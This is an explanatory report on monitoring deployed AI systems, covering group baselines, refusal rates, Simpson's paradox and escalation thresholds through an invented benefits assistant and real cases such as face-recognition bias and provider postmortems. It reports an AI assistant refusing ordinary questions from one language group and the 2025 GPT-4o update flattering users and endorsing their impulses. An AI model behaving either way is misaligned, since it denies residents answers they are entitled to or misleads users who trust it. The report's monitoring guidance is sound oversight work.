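# Monitoring the Behaviour of AI Systems in Use: Group Baselines, Refusals and Escalation Thresholds

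## What it means to monitor an AI system in use

Monitoring an AI system means measuring its behaviour repeatedly while people use it for real tasks. Around 2008 software developers were settling on shared methods for checking a program's quality throughout its life, and engineers later adapted those methods to machine-learning models that classify or predict. Language models are harder to monitor because they produce free text, and there is often no single right output to check against. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines monitoring broadly as any measurement of a system once it is in at least partial operation. This includes watching for changes in behaviour, such as more wrong answers than last month, or refusals (outputs that decline, block or evade a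 request) where the system used to answer.

In an invented example, a city's housing office puts an assistant built on a language model on its website to answer questions about housing benefit. Residents ask whether they qualify, which documents to bring and why a payment has stopped. The assistant handles 100,000 requests a month: 90,000 in English, 8,000 in Spanish and 2,000 in Somali. The requests in each language form a group, meaning a set of cases that the city tracks separately. The city needs to track them separately because Somali requests are 2% of the total, so an overall accuracy figure would barely change if the Somali answers went badly wrong. The company that develops and supplies the system is the provider. The city, which uses it under its own authority, is the deployer, and the law gives them different duties.

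### Why testing before release is not enough

Before launch, the city's staff would write several hundred questions with known answers, put them to the assistant and count the mistakes. Such a test can stop a bad system before it harms anyone, whereas monitoring finds a failure only after a resident has received a wrong answer. But the test covers only one version of the system, on questions that staff thought of, on the day they ran it. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), testing finds certain classes of failure but cannot fully anticipate behaviour in complex social and technical settings.

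Unlike housing staff, residents type fragments on a phone, mix two languages, or describe an eviction letter at length before asking anything. Wording alone can affect how well a system performs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid 2026, on two sets of tasks, with each task given in five reworded forms. Most of the models coped well with simulated technical faults, but many did worse when the same instruction was reworded. The paper also mentions a real system similar to the invented one, a New York City government chatbot that gave illegal business advice.

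Trying a new version on a few real users first can fail to reveal a fault. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's standard tests had generally looked good, as had a trial with a small number of users, though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI relied on the trial in deciding to release the update, and later concluded that the trial had lacked the right signals to show the fault.

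Outputs also vary from one run to the next. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, reports an experiment in which researchers sent one model the same request 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. They had set the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model always choose the most probable next word or word-piece and should in theory give the same answer every time. The answers differed because the load on the server changed. A server processes requests in batches, the batch size depends on how many people are using it at that moment, and the batch size affects the order in which the computer adds up numbers. Each order rounds a little differently, and occasionally the difference changes which word the model chooses.

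Much of this variation is harmless. The 1,000 answers first differed over whether to give the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" or "New York City", and both are true. But correctness can vary too. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports results for a strong agent that operates a computer on a user's behalf. In ten attempts at each task, it succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks and all ten times on only about 36%. On the other 42% or so, it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, so a single test run could have given either result. Those tasks are long, with many chances to go wrong, and a question-answering assistant would probably vary less.

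Rabanser and colleagues measured the same thing but separated consistency from accuracy. They ran each task five times, took the share p of runs that succeeded, and computed (2p − 1)². A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0.36 if four of the five succeed. Averaged over tasks, even the newest models in the study showed only modest consistency, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. The city's assistant can therefore answer a question correctly in testing and still answer it incorrectly for some of the residents who ask it. If it answers correctly nine times in ten and 500 residents ask in a month, about 50 get a wrong answer.

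A system can also change after launch. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once sat idle, and a new instruction told the model to keep its text short. That instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of tests, run after the complaints, showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Anthropic says users' reports helped it find the causes.

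The conditions in which an AI system is used can change even when its software doesn't. If the city council raises the income limit in January, an answer that was right in December becomes wrong. People also start asking for different things. OpenAI noted in 2025 that many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. Both are examples of drift, a change over time in the inputs or in how inputs relate to correct outputs.

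### Counting errors in a sample

The housing office cannot check all 100,000 answers a month, so the city checks a sample, a smaller number of cases chosen to represent the whole. Suppose caseworkers randomly select 1,000 answers about eligibility from one month's English requests and compare each with the ground truth, here the correct decision under the benefit rules. Of the 1,000 applicants, 600 qualify and 400 do not. The assistant wrongly told 48 of the 600 that they did not qualify and 12 of the 400 that they did.

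The error rate is the share of wrong answers, here 60 out of 1,000, or 6%. If "you qualify" counts as the positive answer, 12 of these errors are false positives and 48 are false negatives. The false positive rate is 12 out of 400, or 3%, and the false negative rate is 48 out of 600, or 8%. It is useful to keep the two rates separate because the errors do different harm. A false negative may cost a family money it is owed, while a false positive leads someone to make an application that will fail.

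Another random sample from the same month would have given a slightly different figure. A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range around the estimate. For a large sample the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the observed rate and n the sample size. With p = 0.06 and n = 1,000 the margin is about 1.5 percentage points, so the interval runs from 4.5% to 7.5%. If the caseworkers repeated the exercise many times, about 95 in 100 intervals built this way would contain the true rate. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. The interval covers only the luck of the draw. It does nothing about caseworkers who misjudge answers, or about a sample that leaves out the residents who gave up halfway.

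Published comparisons of models need the same caution. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of language models, scores grammar with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures agreement between a model's answers and the correct ones on a scale from −1 to 1. It reports intervals of roughly 0.03 to 0.04 either side of each model's score and advises against ranking models on gaps smaller than 0.05.

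### The monitoring cycle

Monitoring is a repeated cycle of recording the system's behaviour, sorting the records into groups, comparing each group with a baseline, raising an alarm, acting on it and retesting. For example, it could show that an assistant has begun to refuse ordinary questions in Somali about rent arrears after the provider updated the model.

The city can notice this only if it recorded the date, language and type of question for each request, along with the system version and the output. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that developers should plan this record-keeping before launch, because information about failures and how many people were exposed to them may be unrecoverable later. If the city deletes conversations after a week to protect privacy and never stores a language label, it cannot work out in June how often the assistant refused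 Somali speakers in March.

Staff then split the records by language and compare each group with its baseline, the value they use to judge that group's later results. They compare Somali refusals in June with the Somali baseline. Comparing them with English refusals is a separate check of whether the service is equal, and a gap between languages may have existed since launch.

When the change passes an alarm threshold, the monitoring software reports it to a named person. A sensitive threshold produces false alarms, where the change is due only to chance, while a lax one leaves residents with bad service for longer. Whoever receives the alarm starts by checking whether the change is real, because a logging fault can look the same. The options then include escalation (passing the problem to people with more authority), suspension (here, perhaps, sending Somali requests to human caseworkers)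 and rollback to the earlier version. OpenAI went through these steps quickly in 2025. It finished releasing the GPT-4o update on a Friday and had seen by Sunday that the behaviour was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night as a stopgap, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about a day.

Before the repaired version goes back into use, the city runs its old test questions again and adds the rent-arrears questions the earlier version failed. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) also calls for monitoring results in medicine to shape the requirements, training and tests of the next version.

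### What the provider sees and what the deployer sees

Neither party can run the whole loop alone. The provider knows when it changes the model, its settings or its servers. It also sees traffic from many customers, so it may spot a fault that is too rare for any one customer to notice. But it does not know the city's benefit rules, and it never learns whether a resident whom the assistant turned away was entitled to money. Citing earlier work on transparency, Rao and colleagues likewise say that developers do not know how people use their model unless a deployer monitors that use, or learns about it from its own customers, and passes the information on.

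A provider's engineers may be unable to see even the data on its own servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. Early complaints were hard to distinguish from the normal variation in user feedback. Willison's blog post on the episode, *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that its privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not reported. The company's tests also missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

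The city has case files, appeals, complaints made at the counter, and staff who can read an answer in Somali and know the rules, all of which the provider lacks. But the city cannot look inside the model, may not hear about a change in the provider's settings, and cannot tell whether other cities have the same trouble. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts the information used in monitoring into data on how customers integrate and use a model, data on use within a particular application, and data on impacts and incidents. The provider would hold most of the data on integration and customer use, the city would hold most of the data on its own application, and each would hold some of the data on impacts and incidents. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* divides the work similarly, with developers tracking drift and stability and the adopting organisations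 checking safety in use, and warns that data kept within separate organisations may limit both. A contract can fill some of these gaps, for instance by requiring the provider to announce every change of version and the city to report failures with examples.

### What NIST found about current practice

The fullest survey of these difficulties is by Rao and colleagues, which NIST published in March 2026 as AI 800-4. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 experts from federal agencies, another had 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and the largest had 157 attendees, including model developers, deployers and outside evaluators. The team also collected 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme. The team drew six categories of monitoring from this material, which are shown below with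 a measure that the city might use for each.

| Category | What it asks | Possible measure for the housing-benefit assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of eligibility answers that match the rules |
| Operational | Is the service steady across its infrastructure? | Response times and outages |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and its output good? | Share of residents who ask for a caseworker after an answer |
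| Security | Can it withstand attack and misuse? | Attempts to extract other residents' data |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws, standards and guidelines? | Share of conversations that show the required notices |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Share of eligible households that claim the benefit |

The study notes that its categories overlap, and its table has no row for differences between groups of users. One participant asked how to see whether certain groups suffer a disproportionate share of harm. The study puts this question under large-scale impacts, but a city would want to ask it about every row.

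Participants said that they had no trusted standards or guidelines for monitoring methods and tools, and some did not know whether anyone had assessed the products on sale. They were often unsure what to measure, partly because good measures depend on how the system is used. A measure built for a benefits office may be useless in a hospital. They also reported that it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected", so an organisation can carry out the first four steps of the cycle and have nothing ready for the fifth. The study also identifies baselines, and thresholds for departures from them, as a gap. Correct answers to check the system's output against are often late, costly or missing.

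This is evidence that the problems exist, but only weak evidence of how common they are. The team worked from notes of unrecorded discussions, two of the three workshops were by invitation, and the literature search stopped in June 2025.

Later documents suggest that guidance on what to do after an alarm is still incomplete. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) offers ten voluntary practices, but mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin, still lists monitoring, evidence collection and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work. For now, a city that launches a benefits assistant has to write its own plan for responding when the Somali figures show a problem.

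## How an overall accuracy figure hides failures

Aggregate accuracy is the share of all outputs judged correct, pooled over every user and task. It is also a weighted average of the accuracies of the separate groups:

A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

where a is a group's accuracy and w is its share of all requests. Suppose the provider updates the housing-benefit assistant, and that caseworkers could somehow check every answer in the month before and the month after.

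| Group | Requests a month | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90,000 | 92% | 92.5% | +450 |
| Spanish | 8,000 | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Somali | 2,000 | 88% | 68% | −400 |
| All | 100,000 | 91.76% | 91.81% | +50 |

The update raises overall accuracy from 91.76% (0.90 × 92 + 0.08 × 90 + 0.02 × 88) to 91.81%, even though wrong answers in Somali rise from 240 to 640 a month. Accuracy in English improves by half a percentage point, which on 90,000 requests means 450 more correct answers, slightly more than the 400 that Somali speakers lose.

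A change in one group's accuracy moves the overall figure by that change multiplied by the group's share of answers, so a 20-point fall in Somali accuracy lowers the overall figure by only 0.4 points. If every Somali answer had become wrong and nothing else had changed, the overall figure would have dropped by 1.76 points. A random sample of 1,000 answers has a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way, so the city could easily have attributed the drop to chance.

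The same arithmetic applies when requests are grouped by server rather than by language. One of the three bugs behind Claude's poor answers in August 2025 sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. According to Anthropic, it initially affected about 0.8% of that model's requests. Even if every misrouted request had received a wrong answer, overall accuracy would have fallen by at most 0.8 percentage points, and in a test of 500 questions sent through the same routing, only about four would have reached the wrong servers. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share of misrouted requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

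The share of requests also understated how many people the fault affected. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Some had many, because the routing was "sticky" and tended to send follow-up messages to the same wrong server. From late August, the other two bugs produced different symptoms, including stray Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It said it would build more sensitive ones and run them continuously on its live systems, where a routing error can show up.

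### Groups that nobody recorded

The city can split its figures by language because it stores a language label, but often the relevant label doesn't exist. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) gave the name "hidden stratification" to data containing unrecognised subsets of cases on which a model may do badly.

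A clear example comes from a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains, and the research team measured the model's AUC separately for cases with and without one. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). It was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Since 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, the overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated, and it hid the model's weaker performance on untreated collapsed lungs, which can be fatal.

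In the same paper, a model for hip fractures found 98.1% of them overall but 90.0% of the subtle ones. Only 38 of the 643 fractures were subtle, so the gap rests on about four missed cases and its exact size is uncertain. More recently, *Beyond Metadata* (2026) and *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) both note that failures in medical imaging often don't match the attributes hospitals record. Likewise, the housing assistant could be giving bad answers to self-employed residents in all three languages, and splitting the results by language would not reveal the problem.

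Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, also had to create their own labels. They collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled each photograph by skin type and gender, and ran the photographs through three commercial products that classify a face as male or female.

| Product | Overall accuracy | Error, darker-skinned women | Error, lighter-skinned men |
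|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 93.7% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 90.0% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 87.9% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the photographs and between 61% and 72% of the errors. Splitting the results by gender alone or by skin type alone would have shown a smaller gap. These products are long out of date, and classifying gender is a different task from recognising a person. But the study helped prompt NIST to start testing face recognition for demographic differences in 2019, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that such differences persist in NIST's results.

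### When the mix of requests changes

An overall accuracy figure depends on who is in the data as well as on the system. Buolamwini and Gebru examined an older US government benchmark of test photographs in which 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women and 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. With its error rate for each group unchanged, IBM's product would have had an overall accuracy of about 95% on that mix, instead of 87.9%.

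The mix of requests a deployed system receives changes without anyone planning it. Suppose the housing assistant gets 95% of questions about documents right and 75% of questions about eligibility. In January the council has just changed the rules, and 500 of every 1,000 requests concern eligibility, while the rest concern documents. The assistant answers 475 + 375 = 850 correctly, or 85%. By March only 200 in 1,000 concern eligibility, and it answers 760 + 150 = 910 correctly. Overall accuracy has risen from 85% to 91%, although the assistant's accuracy on each type of question has not changed.

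Now suppose an update in February lowered its accuracy to 93% on document questions and 70% on eligibility questions. In March it answers 744 + 140 = 884 questions correctly, or 88.4%. Accuracy has fallen in each group since January, but the overall figure has risen by 3.4 points. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. It can happen in ordinary data when the groups differ in difficulty and the mix shifts towards the easier one.

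There is a standard way to pull the two effects apart, which Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, take as their starting point. Applied to groups, it reads:

change in A = Σ (new share − old share) × old accuracy + Σ new share × (new accuracy − old accuracy)

The first sum is the effect of the change in mix, here 0.3 × 95 − 0.3 × 75 = +6 points. The second is the effect of changes within groups, here 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × (−5) = −2.6 points. They add up to the 3.4-point rise in overall accuracy, and the city can see that the assistant became less accurate in both groups.

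But the second sum is still an average, so it can hide a drop in one group. For the update that damaged the Somali answers, the mix effect is zero and the within-group effect is +0.05, which looks fine. Singh and colleagues therefore search for any sufficiently large subgroup whose performance has dropped by more than a set amount. Their motivating example is a hypothetical model for predicting hospital readmissions that is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% in another, where a small overall difference could hide serious harm to one set of patients.

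### When one kind of error replaces another

Accuracy counts every error the same. An assistant might answer 1,000 eligibility questions, 600 from families who qualify and 400 from families who don't. Before an update, it wrongly turns away 20 who qualify and wrongly encourages 60 who don't. After the update, it wrongly turns away 60 and wrongly encourages 20. Accuracy is 92% both times, but the false negative rate has tripled from 3.3% to 10%, and 40 more families may go without money they are owed.

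The two kinds of error can also fall on different groups, as they do in a face-search system used by British police. Officers compare a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a doorbell camera, with about 19 million photographs that police took of people in custody. They run around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). For the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), testers ran photographs of 401 volunteers against a database of about 180,000 images. In 3,513 searches the person was in the database and in 3,914 the person was not. A threshold sets how alike two faces must be before the software returns a match. These are the results at a threshold of 0.8:

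| Group | Person in database: correct match found | Person not in database: false match returned |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| White | 98.7% | 0.04% |
| Asian | 99.4% | 4.0% |
| Black | 99.2% | 5.5% |
| Black women | 99.4% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 98.9% | 0.4% |

Splitting only the left-hand column by ethnicity would have shown almost no difference between groups. The Home Office reported that, at the setting police use, the system finds the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is present. It added, without giving numbers, that "in a limited set of circumstances" the software was more likely to wrongly list people from some groups. People whose custody photographs come up by mistake may become suspects.

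Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed the false matches in the test, but the system then found only 91.9% of the people in the database. It found 97.9% of Asian volunteers and 86.9% of Black volunteers, so the gap between the groups moved from false matches to missed matches. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports, from internal documents, that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the threshold. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained, and the chiefs reversed the change the next month.

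Officials would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use. Of the five thresholds the National Physical Laboratory reported, the system found 99% or more of the people present only at those of 0.8 or lower, so the police setting is probably in that range. The 9.9% figure comes from a laboratory test with volunteers and mostly good photographs, and two trained people are supposed to check each match before anyone acts on it. The manufacturer told Biometric Update that later versions had much less bias than the one police were using. As of November 2026, the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's account of an official inspection.

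This system is also a real example of a mix effect. At a threshold of 0.7, searches for people who were not in the database returned a false match 34% of the time when the test gave equal weight to men and women of the three ethnic groups. When the National Physical Laboratory reweighted the same results to match police arrest figures, in which white men are the large majority, the overall rate was 13%, even though each group's own rate was unchanged.

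### When refusals drop out of the count

Many teams calculate accuracy only on the requests that a system answered. Suppose the assistant receives 1,000 requests and answers 800 correctly and 200 wrongly. After an update, it refuses 150 of the same requests, of which it would have got 120 wrong and 30 right. It gets 770 of the remaining 850 right, so accuracy on answered requests rises from 80% to 90.6%, even though the number of residents who get a correct answer falls from 800 to 770.

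This change could still be worthwhile. Wrong answers are down from 200 to 80, and someone who is refused and sent to a caseworker may be better off than someone who is misinformed. But if no caseworker is available, 150 people get no answer, including 30 who would previously have got the right one. The city can't judge the change from either the 90.6% of answered requests that were correct or the 77% of all requests answered correctly. It needs all three counts: 770 correct, 80 wrong and 150 refused.

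In the police test, the National Physical Laboratory avoided this problem by counting a search as having returned nobody when the software could not process the photograph. If it had excluded those searches, a system would have improved its score by rejecting every difficult face.

### What the overall figure is good for

The overall figure is still useful. It draws on every checked case, so its margin of error is smaller than any group's, and it is the quickest way to notice a fault that affects everyone, such as an update that loads last year's benefit rates. The city can also use it to work out the total number of wrong answers and plan staffing. It works well for comparing two versions on one fixed set of questions, where the mix can't change. Average user ratings can't replace it, since favourable results from a user trial helped to hide the fault in GPT-4o.

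*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a sequence of tests for medical models. Staff check whether the data have changed, then whether overall accuracy has dropped by more than a set tolerance, and then which patients the drop affects. If staff followed this order strictly, they would miss the Somali failure, because overall accuracy never dropped. The group checks therefore have to run every month, even when overall accuracy is steady.

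Checking accuracy separately for many groups can produce false alarms. With 20 independent groups and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, even when nothing has changed. This is a fair objection to searching the data afterwards and reporting the worst group, but a much weaker one when the monitoring team has decided beforehand what is worth reporting. Singh and colleagues require an expert to choose the smallest subgroup and the smallest drop worth reporting before the analysis starts, partly because people who receive alarms about trivial changes stop responding to them.

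Some findings are also too strong to be explained by splitting the data into many groups. For false matches, the National Physical Laboratory ran six main comparisons, between genders, ethnic groups, ages, and men and women within each ethnic group. A strict correction divides the usual 5% significance level by six, to about 0.8%. The overall gap between women and men fails this test, because a gap that large would arise by chance 2.5% of the time if the true rates were equal. The gap between white volunteers and the others passes, with a probability below 0.1%, as does the gap between Black women and Black men.

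If the city decided in advance to ignore any group that makes less than 5% of requests, it would avoid many false alarms but would also exclude Somali speakers, who make 2%. It could instead require a minimum number of checked cases for each group, and check a larger share of Somali answers to reach it. If staff happen to find poor results in a subset of requests they hadn't planned to examine, they can treat the finding as a suspicion and test it on next month's requests.

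## Choosing groups and setting a baseline for each

A monitoring team could split the housing assistant's requests in hundreds of ways. Three languages, six kinds of question and two devices already give 36 combinations, and every extra one takes staff time and adds another chance of a false alarm. It makes sense to rank the candidates by how badly a failure would hurt the people in the group, and by whether anyone could act on a difference. For the city, the ranking might look like this:

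| Priority | Group defined by | Possible harm | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Language and dialect | A family with no other source of advice misses a benefit | The city, by sending requests to caseworkers |
| 2 | Task | A wrong answer about an eviction deadline costs someone a home | The city, by taking that topic away from the assistant |
| 3 | Legally protected trait, such as ethnicity or disability | Unlawful discrimination, as well as lost money | The city, once it has data on the trait |
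| 4 | Device or technical route | Often shorter and milder, but for many people | The provider, sometimes within hours |
| 5 | Place or site | One district gets out-of-date local information | The district office |

Another deployer would order these differently. A hospital chain might put site first, because each hospital has its own scanners and patients. Technical routes are worth logging whatever their rank, since recording them takes almost no effort and needs no personal data.

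A label can also be too broad. Raman, Shen and colleagues, in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, cite research showing that speech recognition consistently does worse for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A split by language would group those speakers with all other English speakers. The city's Somali label may likewise cover both standard Somali and Maay, which differ enough that speakers of one can struggle with the other.

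Hiring guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces federal laws against workplace discrimination, offers a possible minimum group size. Under its *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification*, employers compare hiring rates for each racial, ethnic or sex group that makes up at least 2% of the relevant workforce or applicants, but keep records for smaller groups too. Somali speakers, at 2% of requests, would just meet this threshold. The guidance does not require comparisons of combined groups, such as Black women with white men, on the assumption that a neutral procedure fair to each race and each sex is unlikely to harm a combination of them. That assumption is weak for AI systems. In Buolamwini and Gebru's test of face classifiers, the gap was largest for darker-skinned women.

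### Finding out who belongs to which group

The assistant can usually identify the language a resident writes in. Ethnicity, disability and immigration status are harder to determine, and each method of determining them introduces its own kind of error.

The city could ask residents which groups they belong to. People know their own circumstances best, but not everyone answers, and those who skip the question may differ from those who answer it. If the form appears at the end of a conversation, residents who left after a refusal never see it. Raman and colleagues want deployers to collect group labels, but warn that some people, including non-citizens and queer people, cannot always share their identities safely.

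Using account data to assign people to groups avoids asking them a new question. A benefit file, for example, may list a date of birth, a preferred language and a disability. But the file may be years old, a caseworker may have guessed some of the entries, and people asking about benefits for the first time have no file.

Software could infer ethnicity from names or postcodes. This covers nearly everyone, but the software's mistakes tend to hide differences between groups. Suppose the assistant refuses 12% of requests from one group and 2% from everyone else, and only 70% of the requests the software assigns to that group really belong to it. The measured refusal rate is 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 2 = 9%, so the gap of 10 percentage points appears to be about 7. This assumes that the software's mistakes are unrelated to refusals. Inference also creates a sensitive record about people who never agreed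 to it, and Raman and colleagues note that it can expose them to surveillance.

The last method needs no personal data. Staff write pairs of requests from invented residents, identical except for a name or a stated disability, and compare the answers. This isolates the effect of the changed detail, but that detail may signal more than staff intended. A name can suggest class and age as well as ethnicity. Raman and colleagues recall a test of stereotyping that used the word "Norwegian" and so confused nationality with race. Invented requests also have the limits of any test written in advance, and staff cannot use them to estimate how many people a fault affects.

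The city could sensibly start with the language labels it already has, then test with invented residents, and collect sensitive traits only if those steps leave a serious question open. To limit any damage from collecting them, Raman and colleagues recommend gathering as few traits as possible and storing and analysing the trait labels separately from other data.

### What EU law allows

EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, health and political opinions. A city that wants to know whether its AI assistant fails disabled residents therefore needs a legal basis for recording who is disabled. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act gave one, but only to providers of high-risk systems, which the Act regulates most strictly of those it doesn't ban. Van Bekkum's *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (2024) examines this provision.

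In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that rule with a new Article 4a, which extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. According to the regulation, deployers' actions can also cause bias, and biased tools for judging applications for public permits can exclude groups from public services. A European city could therefore rely on the new article whether or not its assistant counted as high-risk.

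The processing must be strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias. For deployers, and for providers of systems that are not high-risk, the bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The text, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prints in full, adds six conditions:

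- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects them with state-of-the-art measures, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- It controls and documents access, so that only authorised people see the data.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
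- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not do.

Under these conditions, a city would have to consider using invented residents before asking real ones about their health. It could not send the provider a list of disabled residents with their conversations, so it would have to calculate the refusal rates itself and pass on only totals. The deletion rule probably prevents it from keeping individual labels for years to maintain a baseline, but monthly totals that identify nobody would work almost as well.

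The EU's data protection bodies had asked in January for a narrow scope and strong safeguards, according to the National Law Review. The rule grants permission but, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out, doesn't require anyone to look for bias. By contrast, the US hiring guidelines (EEOC, 1978) expect employers to keep records by race and sex. If an employer has no such data and employs few people from a group, federal agencies may infer that its hiring harms that group.

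### Five possible baselines

Suppose the assistant refused 12% of Somali requests in June. Whether that looks like a problem depends on the baseline. The table compares five baselines, using invented values.

| Baseline | Value | How 12% compares | Fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group's own past | 12% refused, January to May | No change | One present since launch |
| The group's pre-release test | 11% refused | Almost no change | A weakness the test already contained |
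| Another group | 2% of English requests refused | Six times as high | A decline that affects both groups |
| A fixed minimum | At least 95% answered | Below the minimum | A decline that stays above the minimum |
| The human process replaced | 15% of Somali callers got no answer | Slightly better | Poor service that the assistant inherited |

Somali speakers have had bad service since the launch, but three of the five comparisons show nothing wrong. A test against the group's own past subtracts one month's refusal rate from another's. If the assistant has wrongly refused an extra 10% of Somali requests every month, those 10 points cancel out. The test would flag a rise in English refusals from 2% to 5%, but not a steady Somali rate of 12%.

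A group's own past is still the best baseline for noticing change, because the same sort of people ask the same sort of questions in both periods. Comparing Somali speakers with English speakers is less exact. English speakers may ask about office opening hours while Somali speakers ask about immigration status, in which case part of the gap in refusals comes from the difference in questions. Comparing refusals on the same kind of question in both languages removes some of that effect.

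Staff can repeat the pre-release test on a later version and compare the results. Comparing the pre-release result with live performance is misleading, however, if the test questions are harder or easier than live requests. If they are unusually hard, the baseline will be too low, and live performance could get worse without falling below it.

A fixed minimum answer rate requires no history or comparison group. But someone has to pick the number, and a group's refusals can rise sharply before its answer rate falls below the minimum. For example, the English refusal rate could rise from 1% to 4%, an extra 2,700 refusals a month, without breaching a 95% minimum.

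Raman and colleagues recommend using past records or controlled trials to set human-level baselines that put a system's results in context. These baselines can show whether residents are better off than before. But old telephone logs may omit callers who gave up, and the human service may itself have treated a group badly. If only one caseworker spoke Somali, for example, a system could do slightly better than that caseworker's queue and still serve Somali speakers poorly.

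No single baseline shows both whether a group's results have changed and whether they are good enough. The city could base its monthly alarms on each group's own past results. At launch and every few months after, it could also compare every group with a fixed minimum and with the best-served group. If it had made these comparisons at launch, it would have known about the Somali refusals in the first month.

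### Differences, ratios and the four-fifths rule

When the assistant refuses 2% of English requests and 12% of Somali ones, it answers 98% and 88%. The difference is 10 percentage points either way, but the ratio of the Somali rate to the English rate is 0.90 (88/98) for answers, which seems close to equal, and 6 (12/2) for refusals.

Many people judge such ratios against a threshold of 0.8, the four-fifths rule, which comes from the EEOC's 1978 hiring guidelines. An employer divides the number hired from each group by the number who applied, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. Federal agencies generally treat a result below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact", a substantially different rate of selection that disadvantages a group. In the EEOC's example, an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American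 Indian applicants. The last three groups' ratios are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so only the ratio for American Indian applicants indicates adverse impact.

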